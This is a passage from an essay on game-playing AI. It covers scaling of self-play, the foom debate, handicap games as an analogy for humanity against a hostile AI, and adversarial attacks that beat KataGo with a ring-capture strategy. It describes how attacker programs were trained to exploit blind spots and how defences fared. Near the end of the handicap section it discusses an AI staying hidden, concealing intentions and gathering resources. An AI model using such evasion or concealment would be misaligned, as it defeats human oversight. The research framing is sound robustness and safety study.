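In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Michael Bowling, Neil Burch and colleagues report a strategy of this kind for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win no more than 0.986 mbb a hand against it on average. They give the example of someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation in this game is about 5,000 mbb a hand, so the average would still have a standard error of about 0.64 mbb (5,000 divided by the square root of 61 million). Even after a lifetime of perfect play, the opponent couldn't be confident that their winnings weren't luck. The researchers also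 found that the dealer has an advantage of about 88 mbb a hand under perfect play, which cancels out when the players take turns to deal.

No-limit hold'em, which DeepStack and Libratus play, is much too large for the same treatment, so those programs only approximate an equilibrium.

### Why the guarantee fails with more players

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays £1 to each of the others. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player breaks even on average and nobody gains by changing their strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players start showing heads every time while the third keeps tossing a coin, the third is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses £1 a round on average. This happens even if the other two have the same habit by coincidence.

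This game also has more than one equilibrium. If everyone always shows heads, anyone who switches to tails alone pays £2, and the same is true with heads and tails swapped. A player who learned the game in a group that always shows heads will lose £2 every round after joining two people who always show tails, even though all three are following strategies that belong to some equilibrium.

Six-player poker has the first problem, although the ban on cooperation limits it. No theorem guaranteed that Pluribus couldn't lose, so it had to show its strength by playing professionals. Both problems are severe in Diplomacy, because its players form alliances and depend on shared conventions about which moves signal friendship or betrayal. DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy program, failed with unfamiliar partners for much the same reason as the player who learned to show heads.

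### What more computing power buys

The AlphaGo programs gained about 2,000 rating points in two years. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings of 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, which beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015; 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol; and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. A graph from DeepMind (2017) shows AlphaGo Zero climbing from random play past AlphaGo Lee's level in the first three days, then gaining about 1,450 points over the next 37. The longer run also used a larger network.

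One program's curve doesn't show whether this slowing came from the training method or from a limit on how well anyone can play Go. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, separated these explanations using Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, each trying to connect their own two sides. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure every rating against perfect play. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on seven board sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots, and had them play each other.

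On each board, the best programs played no better than random when they had little computing power. Their rating then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power until they reached perfect play. Adding a row and a column to the board widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points and multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Performance rose smoothly, without the jump that Jones had thought might come when a program hit on a key insight.

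Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same shape in Connect Four and Pentago, two games for which solvers exist. They express the gains as a power law:

odds of winning = (own training computation/opponent's training computation)^α

For both games α was about 0.55, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about 59% of the time. Jones's Hex results correspond to an α of about 1.3, which raises that win rate to 71% (he rounds it to two thirds). Gaining 1,000 rating points takes about 100 times as much computing power at the Hex rate and about 35,000 times as much at the Connect Four rate.

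More computing power does not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that networks for checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, improved with size up to a point and then got worse. Networks trained with different settings played Oware better, so the original ones had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to the structure of these games, in which many different lines of play lead to the same few endings. Those late positions appear very often in training, and the larger networks got better at them but worse at earlier positions that matter more.

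### Steady gains and compounding gains

These curves show steady growth, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of rating points. Growth would compound only if each improvement made the next one take fewer resources or less time.

Self-play does contain a loop of this sort. Before each move, the program searches ahead through possible continuations, which makes it stronger than its neural network would be alone. Training then teaches the network to imitate the moves that the search chose. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. This loop takes a program from random moves to superhuman play without human games, but it doesn't accelerate. Between random play and near-perfect play, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points.

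People made the training process more efficient. KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, learns by a version of AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) credit its developers' changes with making it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs of its kind. The Go programs did not contribute to these changes, because they can only evaluate positions and choose moves.

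In October 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise showed. They had argued for years about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". Yudkowsky had based his case mostly on AI systems that improve themselves. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side even though it did not involve that kind of self-improvement.

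Yudkowsky's first argument was that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. He had understood Hanson to be relying on such knowledge as a barrier to sudden gains. AlphaGo Zero was also a simple system from one laboratory, whereas Hanson expected progress to need many specialised parts from many companies. Above all, Go programs had gone in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

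Hanson replied that the question was how quickly one system could gain on the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. In his experience, people solve most software problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complications is the hard part. He therefore thought one more good tool was little evidence either way, though he granted that neither view was easy to disprove.

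The main question is whether a few simple methods are enough for most tasks, and a Go program can't settle that. I think Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point that the two-year rise shows a program can overtake people quickly without self-improvement, at least where it can practise easily and learn for certain whether it has won. But the scaling curves show no sign of the runaway process he originally argued for. Several years later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, and they beat more specialised programs at many language tasks. That range of tasks makes them more relevant to Hanson's objection than anything in Go.

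### Testing the claim that speed explains the lead

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' lead in chess mainly to speed. Researchers can test part of this claim by switching off the search and letting the network choose a move from the current position alone. If the lead came entirely from fast calculation during the game, the program should then play badly.

| Program | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search | Gain from search |
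|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| KataGo, Go | about 2,738 | about 4,500 | about 1,762 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |

The rows use different rating scales, so ratings can only be compared within a row. Search adds a great deal in every case, but the networks are already strong without it. AlphaGo Zero's network alone is rated close to AlphaGo Fan, which beat a professional.

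Wang and colleagues give two incompatible estimates of KataGo's strength without search. In their main text they call it "competitive with top professionals", but in their appendix they put it at the level of a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738 when the world's top player had 3,845. That gap of 1,107 points means the network would score less than two points in a thousand games against that player. The lower estimate is more convincing because they show how they reached it. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and worked down through a chain of rating differences between programs. They also found that a slightly weaker version of the network had been competitive with some of the top 100 players in Europe on a Go server.

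The chain of ratings assumes that rating differences add up reliably, but the attacks on KataGo in the same paper give reason to doubt this. The chain also starts from a conservative assumption, that ELF OpenGo would beat the best person at least 90% of the time, so the true figure could be higher.

KataGo needs little search to surpass people at Go. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would be among the world's top 500 players with 8 playouts a move (each playout extends the search by about one position) and that it is superhuman beyond 128. A strong human player with several minutes to think might consider about a hundred positions, so KataGo doesn't need a large advantage in calculation during a game. Deep Blue, by contrast, examined more than 100 million chess positions a second.

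Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to imitate the chess engine Stockfish (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024, first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). Stockfish scored every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores, and the network learned to predict them. In a game, the network scores each legal move once and plays the best, without considering the replies.

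The largest version earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in blitz games on the website Lichess. Blitz leaves people little time to calculate, which favors a program that plays without calculating ahead. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical blunders more severely, or that people and programs play each other too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. They also had Stockfish take over when the network was winning easily, because the network tended to waver between different ways of finishing the game.

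Better-designed networks need less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, rated their network at 2,347, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, although theirs looks at each position once and uses about a thirtieth of the computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a closely related network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level without search. The match it reports is weak evidence for this, because BT4 won all five games against a single person rated a little over 2,100.

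Monroe and Chalmers also give an example in which calculation failed. In one tournament game, Leela Chess Zero reached a position that looked lost but contained a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Monroe and Chalmers's network rated a draw as the most likely result and picked the only move that held it. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation stayed that way for more than 100 moves. Search remains valuable overall, though, and Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess engine, relies on it.

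These tests show that faster calculation during the game is not the only reason programs beat strong players. They do not show that a program can beat the very best people without search, since KataGo's network alone falls well short of that.

These results also don't rule out speed in training as a source of the advantage. KataGo played about 57 million games against itself to reach the strength that Wang and colleagues tested. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so KataGo had about 310 lifetimes of practice. The chess networks learned their judgement from programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish scores that would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute, and Monroe and Chalmers trained theirs on 500 million games played by an older program that used search.

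If speed matters mainly in training, Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that few real tasks reward fast calculation supports their argument less. It matters more whether a program can practise a task millions of times and reliably find out how it did, which is possible in Go and impossible for elections. AlphaFold learned mostly from protein structures that laboratories had taken decades to work out. It did not rely on fast calculation against an opponent, and nobody can produce more of those structures by running a program against itself.

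## Handicap games: how much material skill can replace

In the matches described so far, both sides started with equal forces. In an odds game, the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, as in chess, or the weaker side starts with extra stones, as in Go. If the two sides then score equally, the handicap is the amount of material that makes up for the difference in skill. Chess players have long used odds to make games against children and beginners worth playing. Odds games against programs are also relevant to the dispute about superintelligence, because some people hope that humanity's much greater resources would protect it from a system that plans better than people do.

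### An amateur against Stockfish

In a 2023 experiment described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish with pieces removed from the engine's side. Stockfish played at the strongest level Lichess offers, calculating for about a second per move. An online calculator put titotal's rating at about 1,100 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, while Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3,549. By the Elo formula, titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games with equal material.

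Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39. Stockfish started with 30 because it played without its queen, and titotal lost only one game in ten. titotal tried to avoid gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every chance. Once the knights and bishops were gone, a lead of 39 to 30 became 27 to 18, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

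When Stockfish lacked two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost some 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more games to win one. When it lacked only a knight, titotal lost every game.

The difference between those results is surprising, because a rook is usually counted as only one point less than two bishops. According to titotal, a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish could attack through the opening almost as if nothing were missing. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs odds-playing programs, thinks the usual values apply to endgames. For the starting position, he counts a knight as about 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8, where 1 is the value of the pawn in front of the king's bishop. If those values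 add up, titotal had a lead of 7 with the two bishops and only 4 with the rook.

Readers of the experiment objected that Stockfish is the wrong program to use. Its developers improve it by testing it in ordinary games against strong opponents, and it evaluates each move by assuming the best possible reply. This works well in an even game but badly when the program is a queen down against an amateur.

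Suppose a losing program has two possible moves. The solid one gives it a 5% chance of winning. The other sets a trap that wins 60% of the time if the opponent misses the right reply, and loses at once if the opponent finds it. Against someone who misses such replies half the time, the trap wins 30% of the time. Stockfish would still play the solid move, because the trap loses to the best reply. A strong human player giving odds would set the trap, and titotal accepted that a grandmaster might do better than an engine for this reason.

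### Programs trained to give odds

Volunteers have since built odds-playing versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program that learned by AlphaZero's method. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that analyses games from one of these versions, says the versions trained against Maia, a set of networks that imitate human players. The program could therefore learn which positions lead people into mistakes. The commenter, who is somewhat unsure of the details, adds that until recently the program played worse if it searched more than about 1,000 positions, because deeper search found refutations of its best ideas that human opponents would often have missed.

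The change in training made a large difference. According to Leela Chess Zero, a person now needs to be close to International Master strength, a rating of about 2,400, to score half in blitz games when Leela starts without its queen. The figure would be lower in slow games, where people have time to find safe exchanges. Even so, titotal's easy wins against Stockfish at queen odds reflect Stockfish's limits and are poor evidence of what the stronger side can do without a queen.

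Even the trained program can lose to a beginner if it starts without enough of its pieces. One commenter on the LeelaPieceOdds post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, played Leela without its bishops and knights and won after about nine games and 40 minutes. With only its queen and rooks left, Leela could not avoid exchanges for long, and in the endgame the beginner could check each of Leela's few possible moves for danger.

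### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The strictest published test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers offered money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on one graphics card in Kaufman's home.

In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31, or 0.71. A performance rating is the rating that a set of results corresponds to, given the opponents' ratings. Here

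rating lead = 400 × log10(0.71/0.29) ≈ 155

Leela's performance rating was 2,321 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. The sample is small, and if the games were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 2,220 to 2,460. Against the nine titled players, its performance rating was 2,417.

Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and improving young players are often better than their ratings, which would make Leela's result more impressive than it looks. But the organisers moved the players who beat Leela in the first round up to knight odds for the second. This removed people who had just won at rook odds, and probably raised Leela's score at those odds a little.

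The five human wins came from players who steered complicated positions into simpler endgames. Leela's wins came from tactics that, in Kaufman's account, masters can usually see if they have enough time. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97% on Lichess, which compares each move with Stockfish's evaluation, while some people scored 90–92% and lost. The threshold partly reflects the scoring method, since a player who never lets a winning position slip will score highly, but it also shows how few errors players could make and still win with an extra rook.

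Kaufman estimates that in slow games against Leela, a person rated about 2,400 would score 50% at rook odds, and someone rated about 2,600 would do so at knight odds. This event gives less support for the knight figure because it included only two knight-odds games. Leela won both, one of them against the top-rated player there. Kaufman says a faster time control of 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move would raise both figures by about 100 points.

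### What extra thinking time is worth

Kaufman compared the Jerusalem result with blitz games in which Leela had given rook odds to grandmasters in the world's top 50 since February 2025. Most of these games gave the person three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2,714, for a performance rating of 2,909, slightly above Carlsen's peak. Its performance rating was nearly 600 points lower when people had 90 minutes instead of three.

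Chess players usually estimate the gain from blitz to slow games at about 500 points, and Kaufman suggests that the gain is larger in odds games. The comparison can't establish this, because the blitz players were also much stronger. Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose with the strength of its opponents, so some of the difference may come from the players rather than the time control.

A public challenge in March 2026 showed how much an extra second per move can matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes how Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without one knight. At first most people had three minutes for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86% against the strong players in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second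 per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this gave players over a minute on top of their original three.

International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed before Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. Felix Xie, an International Master, had the next best score, 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. Leela's performance was over 100 points lower at the slower speed, though many of its opponents had gained experience in the faster games by then.

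The table gives the rating at which a person would be expected to score 50% against each program. The Leela figures are all Kaufman's estimates or performance ratings from his data.

| Program and missing pieces | Time for the person | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14, two bishops | Casual online games | About 1,100, from one player |
| Leela, two knights | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | About 2,000 |
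| Leela, rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | About 2,400 |
| Leela, knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | About 2,600 |
| Leela, queen, with the opponent missing a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | About 2,600 |
| Leela, rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | About 2,900 |

Two bishops are worth slightly more than two knights, but the first two rows differ by about 900 points. Different players and conditions explain part of the gap, and titotal's figure comes from a handful of games. Training for odds play probably explains much of the rest.

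Games on the open internet are weaker evidence. The odds programs had played more than a million of them by December 2025, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the results overstate the program's strength. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing often continue. Many copy Leela's fast play and leave time unused. They may also resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings. One person's thousand or so games produced a visible spike in the data.

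### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Shin won 2–1. The handicap gave him a lead of about 18 points, or a 99% chance of winning according to broadcast estimates.

Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that Shin had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had no overall limit but had to move within 20 seconds. It also reports that the Go website Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards in parallel. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

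These limits were not severe for KataGo. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If a variation is roughly one playout, that is about 200 times as much search as Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman in an even game.

Shin chose two stones because he expected to lose an even game and thought three would favour him. He said in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that in practice games before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to the program with three stones and never won with two. He began to win some two-stone games once he prepared for the match. Other professionals have lost to KataGo even with three or four stones.

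Shin lost the first game from that 99% position. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He still led into the middle of the game. As his lead shrank, he tried to cut off and capture a large white group in the centre at around the hundredth move. The group escaped, and KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right. He resigned after 245 moves with almost two hours left on his clock. He was 28.8 points behind, a swing of about 47 points since the start.

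Go programs learn to estimate winning chances from self-play, so the 99% is closer to the chance that a program would win if it took over Shin's stones than to Shin's own chance. According to 박, in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까*, Shin put his chances below 10% if a fight broke out in the middle of the game, and at 60–70% or more if he could reach the endgame quietly.

He therefore tried to leave KataGo less room for complications. In the second game he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. He later got into a fight in the centre, and his estimated chance of winning dipped to 89%, but he won by 4.5 points. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he would not have risked the decisive cut if he had been short of time. In the third game he built territory, avoided large fights and won by 11.5 points.

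Three games are weak evidence that two stones make an even match. A player with a one in three chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 26% of the time. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

He also observed that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Stockfish has the same weakness in odds games. Some of KataGo's training games start with handicap stones, which gives it a little relevant practice, but nobody trained it mainly to overcome a deficit against people. The Leela results suggest that a Go program trained that way might be much harder to beat at two stones.

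Shin's method also depended on having the lead. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he said that in an even game he could hardly win by defending and would have to create complications himself. He thought KataGo would beat him more than nine times out of ten in complicated positions.

### From the board to other conflicts

The experiment with Stockfish was part of an argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity in a conflict with a far more intelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it was pointless to work out the details of such a fight because the amateur would lose. In reply, titotal argued that an amateur can win with an extra queen, that people might have a comparably overwhelming advantage in resources if they discovered a hostile AI early, and that some disadvantage must be too large for any amount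 of intelligence to overcome.

Odds games support that last claim, though the extreme case of a bare king against a full army needed no experiment. It is harder to say how large the advantage must be, and on that question the later results weaken titotal's case. Each handicap protected human players much less once developers trained a program to exploit human mistakes. An estimate based on a system not built for the contest is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

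Using extra resources also takes some skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts the value of an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master, but at only about 50 points between typical eight-year-olds. Young children lose pieces so often that one more or less hardly matters. Even within chess, the rate at which material converts into skill changes with the person, the time limit and the program.

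Outside chess there is no agreed way to count material. Chess pieces also can't change sides, and neither player can acquire more before the game, whereas an able adversary in the real world could first persuade people to help it, conceal its intentions or build up resources. Its skill would therefore partly determine how large a handicap it faced. One reader of titotal's post objected that catching a hostile AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, which a sufficiently capable system might win by staying hidden. That is a serious gap in the analogy, and titotal had already granted that secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side.

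Fixed rules constrain people too. Shin couldn't ask another program for advice or cut the power to KataGo's graphics cards, and in a real conflict people might do both. The human players could also learn from earlier games, which a single conflict might not allow. Xiong lost on his first day, Shin lost his first game, and titotal played about 50 games at rook odds to win one. A system planning its first conflict with humanity couldn't rehearse it either, whereas Leela's odds versions practiced against imitations of human players.

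## Games lost to weak opponents: blind spots in superhuman programs

Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone start to beat KataGo in 2026. A few years earlier Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and AI researcher, had beaten a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone start. With nine extra stones, a professional would win virtually every game against any person or program. Pelrine was not a better player than Shin or KataGo, but he had learned a trick by studying the games of a program that Wang and colleagues had trained only to beat KataGo, and that loses to amateurs.

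### Training an opponent for one purpose

A program that learns by playing itself gets little practice in positions that both sides avoid or misjudge. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the attacker, in games against it. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

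The attacker started from random moves and would have lost every game to a strong KataGo, so it first played an early version from KataGo's training history and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won on what was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules that KataGo used give a player no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it. The attacker left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but did badly when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

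### The ring

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the corrected KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

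The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join into a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside, and the ring begins to run out of liberties. An ordinary human player would see the danger, but KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and KataGo plays elsewhere. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring, too late to save the game.

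This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without search. Search helped KataGo surprisingly little. At 4,096 visits a move (a visit is one step of search, much like a playout), the attacker still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. KataGo needs only about a hundred visits to be superhuman in ordinary play. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The attacker used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

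Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics card, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An ordinary Go program trained with that much computing would probably be weaker than KataGo, and the attacker was weaker in every respect except its ability to beat KataGo.

The Elo formula fails badly here. A 95.7% score corresponds to a lead of about 540 points, which would put the attacker far above every professional, yet amateurs beat it. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the attacker. The formula is accurate only when such cycles are absent or much weaker than this one. Ratings are still a good guide to how KataGo does against opponents who play ordinary Go, as all its opponents did until 2022.

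### People learned it too

Pelrine studied the attacker's game records and then played without help from any program. On the Go server KGS he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each searched with 100,000 visits a move.

Leela Zero's defeat matters because the attacker had never trained against it. The attacker itself did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it kept predicting KataGo's replies. But a person could adapt its strategy to a new opponent, and other players have since used it to beat several more programs, including FineArt, which the Chinese company Tencent has never released for others to inspect.

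The method is simple enough to explain in a blog post. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the player should start taking liberties from the surrounding group even if an accurate count shows that the race is lost. The program usually replies with small, slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo made when it was far ahead.

It is not fully clear why the networks misjudge rings. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Wang and colleagues compared ring positions with versions in which changing one stone broke the ring, and found that the network's internal activity differed sharply in only a few places, late in the calculation.

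Wu knew of the weakness before anyone won games by exploiting it. Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing other programs for it in 2020 or 2021 and finding it in all of them. Another two years passed before anyone showed how to reach such a position in a real game, and doing so took a program trained for the purpose.

### Three defences

To correct this weakness, Wu changed KataGo's training in December 2022 so that 0.08% of its practice games started from ring positions, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won none of its 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the improved KataGo, adding about half as much training again, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move.

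Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether any natural defence would hold. They began with later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much practice with rings. New attackers beat these too, usually with a ring of a slightly different size or shape. One attacker found an unrelated flaw, leading KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from capturing one back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. Pelrine won a game with it when KataGo played without search, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes it as hard for people to learn when KataGo searches more.

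For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. In each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But even at 65,536 visits, it lost 42% of games to a new attacker trained with 26% as much computing power as KataGo. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the nine rounds had helped somewhat.

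The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo and the other programs with this weakness used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points, so they might struggle to recognise a ring that spans half the board. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the original researchers' post, suspected this too, and compared extra training to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, a design that can relate any two points on the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it still won 78% of games with the ring, and the original attacker, which had not played it before, won 2.5%. The website describes this program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits, so it is a weaker test than KataGo,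 and Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better.

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
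| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same researchers. The rows don't form a clean trend, because each program faced a different attacker with a different amount of training. They show that about a year and a half of practice with rings had made KataGo harder to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

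Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. But what KataGo learned about one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next, although the differences hardly matter to a person. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays its equal has little to gain from exploring odd positions.

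Another design combines convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested it on 24 recorded games between the ring attacker and KataGo, and the estimated chance that the attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. But the attacker was playing a different program in those games, and the nine rounds showed that doing well against a known attack is little evidence of doing well against the next one.

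In an interview that the Go website Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still called the research problem unsolved. Rings combine with other features of a fight, such as the number of shared liberties, the sizes of the eyes and the presence of a third or fourth group, in too many ways to cover with examples. People usually grasp the idea after seeing a few examples.

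KataGo's developers released their first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving the main training run to them in August. These networks are stronger than the ones in the table, and all the attacks described here predate them. The transformer result gives some reason to doubt that switching to transformers will remove the weakness by itself.

### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

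Chess engines have blind spots as well. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. White can move the rooks around, and Black can just move the king back and forth. A beginner can see that neither side will make progress. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

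The author also describes working on a real puzzle with a friend. After long thought, they chose a line that led to a fortress, and the engine marked it wrong. When they stepped through the engine's preferred line, its evaluation changed to a draw as well. The record of the position is lost, so nobody can check this. The author's claim that Leela Chess Zero does no better in such positions is too sweeping, since a network of the same family found the drawing move in the fortress that Stockfish misread for more than 100 moves.

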